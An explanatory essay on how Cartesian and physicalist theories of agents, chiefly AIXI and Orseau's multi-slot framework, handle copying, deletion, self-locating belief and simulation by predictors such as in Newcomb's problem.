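# Copies and simulations as tests of Cartesian and physicalist theories of agents

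## What do Cartesian and physicalist theories assume about an agent?

In decision theory and the theory of artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that observes and acts in pursuit of a goal. Most formal theories of agents separate the agent from its environment, which is everything else, and assume that the two interact only through the agent's actions and observations. These theories are called Cartesian, after René Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances that interact. The hypotheses of a physicalist theory describe a whole world without labeling any part of it as the agent, so the theory must also include a way to find where in that world the agent's program is running.

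The difference between the two kinds of theory may never affect how one robot in one room behaves. It should affect behaviour when the same program runs in several places, because the Cartesian picture allows for only one stream of actions and one stream of observations. Somebody might copy the agent, simulate it to predict its behaviour, or leave it unable to tell which of several instances it is, and each of these cases tests both kinds of theory. An instance is one physical run of the agent's program, whether original, copy or simulation.

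### The Cartesian loop

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates the Cartesian picture with a man called Alexei who is playing a video game. He interacts with the game only by seeing the screen and pressing buttons, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He may not know which game he is playing, but he can keep every possible game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

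*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives the formal version. At each time step $t$, the agent picks an action $a_t$ from a finite set, and then the environment returns a percept $e_t = (o_t, r_t)$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The history at the start of step $t$ is the record of all earlier actions and percepts, $a_1e_1 \ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$. A policy $\pi$ is a function that gives an action for every possible history, including histories that will never occur.

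An environment $\nu$ is a rule that takes a sequence of actions and returns probabilities for percepts, written $\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$. The double bar marks the actions as inputs, so $\nu$ assigns them no probability. Leike and Hutter also require that percepts up to time $t$ do not depend on actions after $t$. A video game meets this requirement, but a glass box whose visible contents depend on what the agent will do five minutes later violates it.

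The agent's aim is to collect reward, and a discount function fixes how much reward at each step counts. It assigns a weight $\gamma_t \geq 0$ to every step, with a finite total. Writing $\Gamma_t$ for the weight that remains from step $t$ onwards, the value of a policy after a history $h$ is

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \geq t} \gamma_k r_k\Big],$$

the expected discounted reward still to come, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Setting $\gamma_t = 1$ up to some step $m$ and 0 afterwards gives an agent with a fixed lifetime that does not care when its rewards arrive.

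### AIXI

The loop leaves open what the agent believes about its environment. AIXI, the ideal agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, fills the gap by considering every computable environment at once and favouring the simple ones. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the fixed-lifetime version in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

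The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that might be the environment, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and $U(q, a_1 \ldots a_m)$ is the string of percepts that $q$ prints when given the agent's actions as input. The last sum runs over all programs that print exactly the percepts under consideration. These include the percepts the agent has already had, so the sum excludes any program that contradicts the history. Each remaining program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so each extra bit of length halves its weight.

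The square bracket adds up the rewards from the present cycle $k$ to $m$, the last cycle of the agent's life. The sums and maxima in front of it alternate up to cycle $m$. The sums average over what the environment may send, and the maxima pick the best action at each of the agent's turns. The arg max returns the first action of the best plan.

Suppose only two programs still fit the history, one 10 bits long and the other 12, and one cycle remains. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer, so AIXI assigns them probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent. If the shorter program gives a reward of 1 for "left" and 0 for "right", and the longer gives 0 for "left" and 3 for "right", then the expected reward is 0.8 for "left" and 0.6 for "right", so AIXI chooses "left".

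Leike and Hutter use an equivalent way of setting this up that also covers environments with chance in them. They form the mixture

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}),$$

where $w_\nu$ is the prior weight of environment $\nu$, positive for every environment in the class, and define AIXI as a policy with the highest value in $\xi$. Its optimality holds in just this sense. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the point, no agent has a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments under the simplicity weights, though in a particular environment some other agent may well do better. The weights matter a great deal here. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recalls a "dogmatic" prior, under which the agent is nearly sure that any departure from some arbitrary policy will bring zero reward forever. An agent with that prior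 has every reason to stick to the policy, however poor it is.

Hutter himself now describes AIXI as a "Cartesian dualist". *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) applies the label because AIXI assumes that its policy is fixed and that nothing in the environment can overwrite it. AIXI is also not computable, while the environments it considers are, so no program $q$ can carry out AIXI's calculation. Some programs may mimic an AIXI for a while, but none of the possible worlds AIXI considers has AIXI running inside it.

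### Why physics needs a bridge rule

Even if the real world is physical, physics alone does not supply the environment $\nu$. An environment takes actions and returns percepts, whereas a physical law takes the state of the world and returns a later state. No quantity in the equations of physics has the role of "observation", and actions are not a free input, since the agent's motors obey the same equations as everything else. To get an environment from physics, one has to add a bridge rule, which specifies which physical events count as the agent's observations (the voltages in a certain camera, say) and which count as its actions (the current into a certain motor).

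*Building Phenomenological Bridges*, an online essay, gives a small example. An imaginary agent, Cai, believes it is the middle tile of a three-by-three grid. The tiles are black, white or grey and change by fixed local laws. Cai sees only patches of cyan, yellow and magenta, and wants to predict the next ones. One hypothesis has a simple bridge rule, in which black always looks cyan, white yellow and grey magenta. To fit the data, it needs complicated physics, in which grey and white neighbours swap shades, except that a white tile between a white and a grey one turns black, and black tiles have rules and exceptions of their own. A rival hypothesis has simple physics, in which grey and white neighbours swap shades and nothing else ever happens. However, its bridge rule needs an exception that makes a grey tile to the north look cyan, as if it were black.

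Both hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen, but they predict different colours in the future. So the agent has to get the bridge rule right as well as the physics, and a hypothesis can make either one simpler by making the other more complex. The essay describes absurd results at both extremes. If bridge rules can be arbitrarily complex, the universe could be a single apricot whose atoms each connect to some elaborate experience. Too strong a demand for simple bridge rules would mean that the world has to consist of objects shaped like the agent's own mental states.

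Hutter reached a similar conclusion from physics, without any agent to design. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, considers the binary numerals written one after another, 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on, as one endless string. Every finite string occurs in it somewhere, and so does a complete record of our universe, if that record is finite. As a theory of everything the string is very short and leaves nothing out. It also predicts nothing until one knows one's place in it, and stating the place takes as much information as writing out the record. Hutter therefore asks for a complete theory in two parts, an account of the world and a rule that locates the observer. The better theory, in the summary that *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) gives, is the one whose two parts have the smallest combined length. (How many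 bits a bridge rule costs will matter once an adversary can arrange for a cheaper one.)

This brings AIXI's inventor about halfway to physicalism. Each hypothesis starts with a description of the world, but it must also include the observer's location, which does not follow from that description. Simplicity is the criterion for choosing between the candidates.

### Putting the world first

A fully physicalist theory would start with an agent specified as a program and a hypothesis that describes the world. From these it would derive which physical processes run the program, and on what inputs. If three processes run it, the agent has three instances, and the theorist doesn't have to provide for this in advance. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, whose hypotheses are joint beliefs about physics and the outputs of programs, is a detailed attempt at such a derivation.

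Demski and Garrabrant give Alexei a counterpart, Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She is smaller than that world and made of the same kind of parts. Demski and Garrabrant remark that a world much bigger than the agent has room for other copies of it, and that such copies would leave the agent without well-defined input and output channels. The channels are well defined if the agent's action takes effect in one place and its next observation comes from one place. If a second machine runs Emmy's program with Emmy's memories, her decision to go left moves two bodies, and "her next observation" could refer to either of two camera images, which may differ. Emmy therefore no longer has the function from actions to observations that Alexei relied on.

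Putting the world first makes choice harder to explain. Alexei can compare the outputs of a function for different inputs, but Emmy's action is itself a fact about the world, and only one action happens. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the problem with a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. An agent that knows it will take the ten assigns probability 0 to taking the five. If it then asks what would follow from taking the five, the usual formula for conditional probability, $P(B \mid A) = P(B \,\&\, A)/P(A)$, gives $0/0$, which is undefined.

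Using proof instead of probability can make the problem worse. An agent might look for a proof that one bill leads to more money than the other. If it proves "taking the five yields 5, and taking the ten yields 0", it takes the five. The sentence is then true, because the agent doesn't take the ten, and logic counts a conditional with a false first half as true. Since proving the sentence would make it true, Löb's theorem, a result about systems that reason about their own proofs, implies that a proof exists. Given enough time to search, the agent ends up with five dollars. A physicalist theory must therefore both identify the agent in the world and specify what would happen if the agent acted differently.

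### Three cases and three ways to fail

Copying an agent is the simplest test. Demski and Garrabrant imagine two robots, Emmy Model 1 and Emmy Model 2, with the same source code and the same experiences. The robots are in separate rooms and play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If Emmy 1 counts the other robot as part of her environment, she defects. If she thinks of her decision as controlling both robots, she cooperates. According to Demski and Garrabrant, which choice is right depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself".

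Newcomb's problem is the standard example of simulation by a predictor. An agent can take a closed box alone or also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. Before the agent chooses, the predictor simulates it and puts a million dollars in the closed box only if the simulated agent takes that box alone. This environment is policy-dependent because the contents of the closed box depend on what the agent would do, not just on what it has done.

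The remaining case concerns an agent that does not know which instance it is. A technician copies an agent overnight and starts the two instances in identical rooms, one with a door onto a street and the other onto a courtyard. Both wake with the same history. Each may know every physical fact about the building and still not know what is behind its own door. It lacks a self-locating belief, a belief about which instance, place or time is its own. The cases can overlap because the simulated agent in Newcomb's problem may be unable to tell that it is the simulation.

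A theory can fail such a test by giving no answer until someone makes an extra choice. AIXI's formula takes one string of percepts. After the copying, the old string has two continuations, street and courtyard, and the formula doesn't select between them. One could stipulate that the string continues in the street room, or that a fair lottery decides. Either stipulation gives AIXI something definite to predict, but the answer then comes from the stipulation. This is perhaps the mildest failure, since one can add the choice openly and examine its consequences.

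The problem is worse if the theory does make predictions but they cannot be right for both copies. Both instances run the same program on the same history, so they make the same forecast. If the forecast is "street, for certain", the instance at the courtyard door is wrong. If the forecast gives probability $p$ to the street, the usual logarithmic penalty for the two instances together is $-\log_2 p - \log_2(1-p)$ bits. Its minimum is 2 bits, one for each instance, at $p = 1/2$. Neither more intelligence nor more shared data would lower this minimum.

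A theory can also leave its agent open to exploitation. Demski and Garrabrant describe predictors that control an agent by choosing which prediction to tell it. Suppose an agent hands over its money if told that it will, and keeps the money if told that it won't. Either prediction would come true, so a predictor that wants the money tells the agent it will pay. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent has some control too, because the predictor's choice depends on how the agent would respond to each prediction, and the agent could have had a better pattern of responses. Such a loss therefore counts against a theory if the theory recommends the bad pattern, but counts much less if any agent in the same position would have lost.

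Physicalist theories call for the same suspicion. A physicalist theory's answer about copies may follow from its description of the world, or it may depend on a choice somebody built in earlier, such as what counts as running a program or how much each instance matters. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* gives a reason for doubt, because it points out that an agent's data and its physical hypotheses come in different formats and something has to connect them. Its sequel, *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, calls bridge hypotheses "extremely awkward" and treats the idea that one can speak of a correct bridge at all as only a hope.

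Demski and Garrabrant have a related worry about decision problems in general. They think that anyone who writes down a problem and asks which agent would do well in it has already divided the world into a place for the agent and everything else, and that making this division is most of the work. The descriptions of the robots, the boxes and the two rooms all make it, since each names the agent and lists its instances before any theory is applied. A physicalist theory has an advantage over AIXI here only if its own rules can identify those instances from the physics.

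## What does an AIXI-like agent do when it can be copied?

When an agent has two copies, AIXI's formula does not specify which copy's percepts to use. Orseau (2014), in *The Multi-Slot Framework*, rebuilt AIXI's setting so that the environment can copy and delete agents. In a companion paper, *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents* (2014), he worked out what several agents related to AIXI would do in that setting.

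Orseau was interested in personal identity. A teleporter scans a person's body, takes it apart and rebuilds it somewhere else, and philosophers disagree about whether the person who steps out is the one who stepped in. The question is easier to study with an artificial agent, because one can offer it a reward for teleporting and calculate whether it accepts. Orseau reasons that if a rational agent turns the reward down, then something about the procedure does not preserve identity, and the agent that would collect the reward is not the agent that chose.

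### Slots

A slot is a place that can hold and run one agent's program, such as a computer or a robot body. At the start, only slot 1 holds an agent. At each time step, every agent acts, the environment copies agents from slot to slot or deletes them, and each remaining or newly copied agent then receives an observation, from which it reads its reward. Agents remember their own actions and observations. They do not see their slot numbers or learn that the environment has copied them, unless an observation reveals this.

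For most of his results, Orseau assumes that what happens to an agent can depend only on its own history and on the slots involved, so agents cannot affect one another. This means he doesn't have to solve how agents as powerful as AIXI should predict each other, which he treats as an open problem. The assumption also excludes predictors like the one in Newcomb's problem, so these results concern only copying.

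The slots largely replace a bridge rule. The theorist lists in advance the places where an agent can be and the observations that go to each, so nobody has to find the agent in the physics. A physicalist theory has to handle the same cases without such a list. Orseau and Mark Ring had earlier proposed a more radical model, in which the agent is a collection of bits in the memory of the machine that computes the world. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is useful as a theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

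### What counts as the agent's future

AIMU is a better-informed relative of AIXI. It knows the true environment and picks the policy with the highest expected reward in it. In the slot setting, AIMU knows where the environment will put each copy and what each copy will see, up to chance. It still cannot begin its calculation, because "its future rewards" has no fixed meaning once it has several successors. Orseau lists candidates. An agent in slot $i$ could count

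- only the observations that arrive at slot 1;
- only those that arrive at slot $i$;
- only those that arrive at the slot whose number is the $t$-th prime;
- only those of the first of its copies;
- those of all its copies, perhaps with some weighting;
- only those of the copies that get the lowest reward;
- those of every agent with exactly the same history, related or not;
- those of every agent that shares an ancestor with it;
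- those of every agent that has at some point output the actions 11011.

A few of these are presumably jokes, but the formalism gives no reason to reject them. The answer is clearly undefined here, and more knowledge of the environment would not help AIMU, which already knows everything about it.

Orseau develops two kinds of agent from the list. The copy-centred agent, which he also calls a "contentist", counts the observations of all its direct copies equally. The slot-centred agent, or "locationist", counts only what happens in one slot. That slot is either fixed in advance (the static version) or whichever one the agent thinks it is in now (the dynamic version).

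Suppose the environment involves no chance and the agent's history reveals its slot. If action $a$ after history $h$ leads to $n$ copies, and copy $j$ receives observation $o_j$ with reward $r_j$, then the copy-centred value of the action is

$$V(h,a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[\,r_j + \gamma\,V(h\,a\,o_j)\,\big].$$

Here the discount is a constant factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 per step. An agent that leaves no copies has no further observations, so its future is worth 0.

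Without the factor $1/n$, every copy would have a weight of 1, and the total reward could be infinite, because the number of copies may grow faster than the discount shrinks. For example, if the copies double at every step and $\gamma = 0.9$, a constant reward contributes 1.8 times as much at each step as at the one before. Some smaller weights are therefore necessary, but Orseau says that he chose equal ones "arbitrarily". He suggests that the agent can be interpreted as caring about all its copies, or as expecting to become one of them without knowing which.

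When several agents share a history, each must also guess which slot it occupies. In a deterministic environment, Orseau's rule gives each of their slots the same probability. If the agents in slots 3 and 8 share a history, for example, each assigns probability one half to being in each slot. This even split is a rule about self-locating belief, and here it follows from the definition of the agent. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* has related formulas for self-locating belief.

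The guess creates a problem for the dynamic slot-centred agent. Suppose it knows it is in slot 3 and that the environment is about to copy it to slots 3 and 8, with the same observation in both. It cares only about slot 3, but its successor there won't know which of the two slots it is in and will act for the benefit of both. The agent therefore has to plan around a successor whose aims differ from its own, and Orseau includes this in its value function.

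### Cut and paste

In the first experiment of *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents*, the agent repeatedly chooses between staying in its slot for a reward $R'$ and moving to the next slot for a reward $R$. Moving immediately erases it from the old slot, so there is never more than one agent.

The copy-centred AIMU compares $R' + \gamma V$ for staying with $R + \gamma V$ for moving. The future value $V$ is the same in both cases because the environment will offer the same choice again wherever the agent is, so the agent moves if and only if $R$ exceeds $R'$. The slot-centred AIMU counts rewards from only one slot. Moving empties that slot, so moving is worth 0, while staying is worth at least $R'$. As long as $R'$ is positive, this agent never moves, however large $R$ is.

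Both agents know everything about the environment and agree on what will happen. They disagree only about which future is theirs, and no observation could settle that. Each agent's answer is definite, but it comes from the value function the theorist chose.

### Copy, paste and delayed deletion

In the second experiment, the original briefly remains after the agent is copied. If the agent declines, it stays and gets $R'$ as before. If it accepts, the environment copies it to another slot and also keeps it in the old one. The copy gets $R$ and will soon face the same choice. The original gets 0, takes one more action, which has no effect, and disappears before it receives another observation.

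Nothing about the situation changes from one choice to the next, so the best policy is either always to accept or always to decline. Always declining is worth $R' + \gamma R' + \gamma^2 R' + \cdots = R'/(1-\gamma)$. For always accepting, half the weight goes to the old slot, which contributes a reward of 0 now and nothing afterwards, and half goes to the new slot:

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(R + \gamma V), \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = \frac{R}{2-\gamma}.$$

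The copy-centred AIMU thus accepts if and only if

$$R > R'\,\frac{2-\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward for accepting has to be more than 11 times the reward for declining, and with $\gamma = 0.99$, more than 101 times. The 11 can be derived from a single acceptance. If $R' = 1$, declining forever has a value of 10. An agent that accepts once and then always declines gets half of $R + 0.9 \times 10$, which exceeds 10 only if $R$ exceeds 11. $R$ has to be this large because accepting once halves the value of all the agent's later rewards, and $R$ alone has to make up for that loss.

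This result is strange compared with the first experiment. In both, one agent survives in the new slot and receives the reward $R$. The only difference is that a second instance exists for one extra step, yet this makes the copy-centred agent require a reward eleven times as large. Orseau remarks on how much even an "ephemeral" copy matters, but does not treat this as an objection.

The premium comes entirely from the factor $1/n$. If each copy had a weight of 1, always accepting would be worth $R + \gamma R + \cdots = R/(1-\gamma)$, and the agent would accept whenever $R$ exceeds $R'$, just as with cut and paste. Infinite totals are not a problem here, because there are never more than two agents at a time, so an agent that merely cares about its copies could use these full weights. Only an agent that expects to become one of the copies needs weights that sum to 1, and it then treats the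 procedure as carrying a 50% chance of death. The elevenfold premium therefore depends on the theorist's assumption about which copy the agent will become.

The agent's choice also depends on where the zero of the reward scale lies. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that an AIMU with non-negative rewards avoids certain death, while one with only negative rewards seeks it, because receiving no further percepts amounts to a reward of 0 for ever. The same holds for deletion. With $R = R' = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the copy-centred agent declines. If we subtract 2 from every reward that any instance receives, declining for ever is worth −10 and always accepting is worth about −2.7, so the agent accepts. Such a shift changes no decision in the ordinary setting, where the agent always gets a next percept.

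The slot-centred AIMU again declines whatever the offer, provided $R'$ is positive. Accepting would bring its slot a 0 and then nothing.

### Why AIXI never expects deletion

AIXI starts with less information than AIMU, so it avoids AIMU's difficulty of having to identify its own future from a description of the slots. Each instance applies the formula to the string it remembers and gets a forecast for the next percept, so the calculation works after copying as well as before. However, it is doubtful whether the forecast should be believed.

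Orseau proves that AIXI, given a suitable history, chooses the option with the larger reward in both experiments. For rewards between 0 and 1 and any positive margin, there is a history after which AIXI accepts if $R$ exceeds $R'$ by more than the margin, and declines if $R'$ exceeds $R$ by more than the margin. AIXI therefore requires no premium to accept in the delayed-deletion experiment.

In the proof, every instance that faces the choice remembers receiving $R$ each time it accepted and $R'$ each time it declined. A very short program, "give $R$ for accepting and $R'$ for declining", fits this record perfectly. As the history grows, it rules out more of the rival programs, until nearly all the weight is on the short program and those that make the same predictions about the future. Each time the agent accepts, the instance in the old slot receives a 0, which contradicts the short program.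 But that instance has only one more action, which affects nothing, and is then deleted along with its memory.

Martin and colleagues found a more general form of the effect. The probabilities that AIXI gives to the possible next percepts may sum to less than 1, and they interpret the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. Each new percept is evidence for hypotheses on which survival was likely. A hypothesis with an even chance of death at every step loses half its weight relative to a safe one each time the agent survives, so after ten steps its relative weight has fallen by a factor of 1,024. They prove that on the path AIXI follows, its estimated probability of death tends to 0 whatever the true risk, but add that it may still expect death from actions off that path. An AIXI that has never agreed to be copied therefore has only its prior to go on, and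 it becomes confident that copying is safe by repeatedly agreeing to it and surviving.

In a world with a single stream of percepts, this is sensible learning. An agent that remembers surviving 1,000 supposedly even chances of death should doubt that the chances were even, because such a run would have a probability of $2^{-1000}$. This argument does not hold when the agent is copied. After 1,000 acceptances, some instance is certain to remember surviving every time, so having that memory is no evidence about which copy one will be next time. AIXI's answer is therefore definite but questionable. Its forecast comes true for every instance that goes on to make another forecast, but it is false for one of the two successors at each acceptance. Someone who thinks the agent simply is the surviving line would say AIXI is right every time.

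Orseau defines versions of AIXI whose hypotheses include copies. They consider every computable slot environment of the restricted kind, and he expects them to behave much like plain AIXI, because their observations give them no information about other copies and a hypothesis with one agent explains their history just as well. To get a different result, he has to restrict the agent to hypotheses in which accepting leads to copying and delayed deletion, leaving only the slot numbers unknown. The copy-centred AIXI then behaves exactly like the copy-centred AIMU and asks for the full premium.

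### The red and blue rooms

In his conference talk on the two papers, Orseau illustrated the difficulty with a story about a person. You go to sleep in a grey room, and during the night an automated process duplicates you and moves the left copy to a blue room and the right copy to a red room. In the morning, the copy in the blue room gets $100,000 and the copy in the red room dies painlessly. Do you accept the deal?

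Suppose somebody has already forced you through the procedure on 1,000 nights, without pay, and you woke in the blue room every morning. Do you accept? Then you learn that on the 1,001st night the left copy will go to the red room and the right copy to the blue one. Do you accept now?

Orseau leaves the questions open. The last one is hard because the rules "I always wake as the left copy" and "I always wake in the blue room" fit the 1,000 mornings equally well. On the 1,001st, the first rule predicts death and the second predicts 100,000 dollars. An agent that learns as AIXI does would favour the rule with the shorter program, and which rule that is may depend on how the agent's percepts encode the rooms and the announcement. Waiting for the result doesn't help either, because whoever wakes in the blue room will remember 1,001 blue mornings and take the second rule as confirmed, and this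 would have happened under any arrangement of the rooms. To someone who gives both copies equal weight, neither the 1,000 mornings nor the swap makes any difference, since one copy wakes in each room every time.

The static slot-centred AIXI has a formal version of this problem. Orseau again allows only the copying-and-deletion hypotheses, sets $R$ equal to $R'$, and supposes that something forces the agent from the start to follow a fixed computable policy, such as always accepting or never accepting. If the agent is forced for long enough, it will keep following the policy forever afterwards.

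The agent counts only rewards received in slot 1, and only if it has been there all along. It therefore expects no reward under any hypothesis on which it has already left slot 1, so these hypotheses don't affect its choices, although no observation has refuted them. On some of the remaining hypotheses, the agent will leave slot 1 at a later date even if it follows the policy. As each date passes, another of these stops affecting its choices, and the combined weight of those that remain shrinks towards 0. On another hypothesis, the agent stays in slot 1 as long as it follows the policy and moves to slot 2 as soon as it deviates. This hypothesis has a fixed weight, so it eventually outweighs all the hypotheses on which following the policy is dangerous. Since $R$ equals $R'$, the agent would also gain nothing from deviating that could offset the risk.

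So an agent that has always accepted keeps accepting, because it believes, or as Orseau also puts it, hopes, that it has never left its slot. In the environment he describes, an agent that accepted 1,000 times in a row is in slot 1,001, and by its own standard it lost everything at the first step. A slot-centred AIMU would have declined from the start. This behaviour resembles that of an agent with the "dogmatic" prior, except that the theorist has to build the fear of deviating into that prior, while here the fear follows from what the agent counts as itself. The slot-centred agent's answer is definite but harder to defend than AIXI's, because the agent dismisses possibilities on the ground that it would gain nothing if they were true.

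### An environment that copies everyone

Orseau also constructs an environment that copies every agent at every step. At step $t$, one copy of the agent in slot $i$ stays there and observes 0, and the other goes to slot $2^{t-1}+i$ and observes 1. After $t$ steps there are $2^t$ agents, and each possible string of $t$ observations belongs to exactly one of them.

He calls this environment universal because it simulates all the others. For any deterministic environment with one agent and binary observations, exactly one slot after every step contains an agent whose whole history fits that environment. This holds at each step because, if the history in some slot fits so far, the environment responds to the agent's next action with either 0 or 1, and one of the agent's two copies observes that response. For instance, if the simulated environment echoes the agent's last action and the agent outputs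 1, 0, 1, the matching agent goes from slot 1 to slot 2, stays there at the second step, and goes to slot 6 at the third. In the same way, after enough steps some agent has a history that reads like a series of chess games.

In the universal environment every string of length $t$ is certain to occur, whereas a fair coin gives each one a probability of only $2^{-t}$. An agent whose hypotheses include the universal environment can never find evidence against it. Relative to the coin, its weight doubles at every step, growing by a factor of about a million after 20 steps. Orseau points out that this does not affect the agent's choices, because the observations are the same whatever anyone does. (A variant that swaps 0 and 1 according to the action would have some effect.) He does think it raises questions about what an agent can know of its world.

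The doubling comes from a rule that gives a hypothesis full credit if any agent in it has the right history. If credit were instead proportional to the share of a hypothesis's agents that have that history, the universal environment would do no better than the coin. AIXI's original setting has only one agent, so the two rules always agree there and it provides no basis for choosing between them. The weight of the universal environment is therefore undefined until a rule is chosen.

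At the end of his talk, Orseau asked how AIXI would behave in the universal environment but left the question open. Each instance can still run AIXI's formula on its own string. An instance that has seen only zeros for a long time will confidently expect another 0, but one of its two successors will observe a 1. An instance whose string reads like a game of chess will plan its next move carefully, although no move affects what its successors observe.

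## What goes wrong when a predictor simulates the agent?

When a predictor simulates an agent, the simulated instance's choice determines what the real one will find, whereas in Orseau's copying experiments no instance could affect another.

The standard case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. The agent takes either an opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both that box and a transparent box that holds $1,000 ("two-boxing"). The predictor has already run the agent's program, and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if the program one-boxed. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism with Alex Appel, points out on the podcast AXRP that one-boxers get a million dollars and two-boxers get a thousand, even though taking both boxes looks obviously better. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike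 and Hutter, 2015) cites a 2009 survey in which 31.4% of philosophers favoured two-boxing and 21.3% favoured one-boxing.

### Why AIXI has no such environment

An environment in AIXI's class takes the history $h$ and the latest action $a$ and returns probabilities $\nu(e \mid h, a)$ for the next percept $e$. An environment with a predictor also needs the agent's whole policy $\pi$ as an input. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, a post in Kosoy and Appel's series on infra-Bayesianism, describes such policy-dependent environments, whose probabilities can be written $\nu(e \mid \pi, h, a)$.

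The difference is easiest to see if both boxes are transparent, so that the agent sees whether the million is there before it acts. Take two policies that act identically until they see the boxes, after which one always one-boxes and the other always two-boxes. The predictor shows the first a full box and the second an empty one. An environment in AIXI's class must give "full" the same probability under both policies, because their actions so far are the same. But this predictor makes the probability 1 for the first policy and 0 for the second, so no environment in the class can represent it.

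With an opaque box the problem is less visible, because the agent learns the contents only after acting. The rule "pay $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for both" is an ordinary environment, and it gives every policy the correct payoff. But it describes a box whose contents respond to the choice as the agent makes it, when in fact the predictor filled the box earlier. AIXI gives this rule some weight $r$. It also gives weight $f$ to programs on which the box is already full and weight $e$ to programs on which it is already empty, with $f + e + r = 1$. The expected payoffs are

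$$\text{one box: } (f + r)\cdot 1{,}000{,}000, \qquad \text{both: } f\cdot 1{,}001{,}000 + (e + r)\cdot 1{,}000.$$

One-boxing is better by $1{,}000{,}000\,r - 1{,}000$, so AIXI takes both boxes whenever $r$ is below 1/1000. We should expect this of an AIXI that has encountered only ordinary boxes, because a responsive box would be an exception to everything it has seen. If that exception adds ten bits to the shortest program, the weight of the responsive-box hypothesis falls by a factor of 1,024. An AIXI with a different history or universal machine might one-box.

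AIXI's hypotheses do not include the true explanation, because the predictor runs AIXI's own program and none of the programs AIXI considers can do that. Kosoy says that agents in general have this problem, because an agent has to work with all its hypotheses and so is too big to fit inside any of them. An agent therefore cannot fully describe a world that contains a predictor of that agent.

Playing Newcomb's problem many times may not help either. An AIXI that two-boxes in every round finds the opaque box empty every time, and a program in which that box is always empty fits these observations at least as well as the truth does. AIXI would have to try one-boxing to find out otherwise, and it expects to lose $1,000 by doing so.

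### Treating the choice as evidence

Everitt and his co-authors try to relax the Cartesian model by adding a hidden state $s$ that influences both the agent's action $a$ and the percept $e$ it then receives. In Newcomb's problem, $s$ is the content of the opaque box. For a single decision, the joint probability of the hidden state, action and percept is $P(s)\,P(a \mid s)\,P(e \mid s, a)$.

AIXI has no counterpart to the factor $P(a \mid s)$, which gives probabilities to the agent's own actions. With the same model, causal decision theory treats an action as an outside intervention that cannot change what is already in the box, so the agent's belief about the box remains $P(s)$. Evidential decision theory treats the action as evidence about the box and uses $P(s \mid a)$.

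Everitt and colleagues calculate each agent's expected payoffs for a box that is equally likely to be full or empty and a predictor with an error rate of $\varepsilon$. For the causal agent, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000, whatever $\varepsilon$ is. For the evidential agent, one-boxing is worth $(1-\varepsilon)\cdot 1{,}000{,}000$ and two-boxing $1{,}000 + \varepsilon\cdot 1{,}000{,}000$. With an error rate of 1%, that is $990,000 against $11,000. The evidential agent one-boxes as long as the error rate is below 49.95%, so the predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than chance.

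Causal and evidential decision theory can both be extended to agents that act repeatedly, as AIXI does. Causal decision theory has one natural extension, while evidential decision theory has two, because the agent can treat either its next action or its whole remaining policy as evidence. In the plain Newcomb problem, the causal version two-boxes and both evidential versions one-box. Two variants of the problem expose weaknesses in both theories.

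In one variant, the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it two-boxes. If the offer comes before the prediction, the causal agent signs, because the contract will make it one-box and so cause the predictor to fill the box. It values signing at $700,000 and refusing at $501,000. Both evidential agents refuse, since they will one-box anyway. The causal agent can therefore be exploited, because it pays $300,000 to stop its own decision rule from making it two-box.

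In the other variant, the agent may look into the opaque box for free before choosing. Both evidential agents decline to look. They know that once they had seen the contents, their choice would no longer be evidence about what is in the box, so they would take both boxes. If the box were transparent, they could not avoid seeing the contents, and a predictor that foresaw their choice would leave it empty.

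Evidential reasoning also fails in a problem without a predictor. A parasite makes its hosts more likely to pet kittens. Petting is pleasant and doesn't cause infection, but the evidential agent refuses to do it because petting would be evidence that it is infected. Everitt and colleagues conclude that neither evidential nor causal decision theory is the final answer, and that neither is fully physicalist, because the agent doesn't model its environment as containing itself. When two machines run the same program, their outputs must agree as a matter of logic, but the causal graphs can't represent this link.

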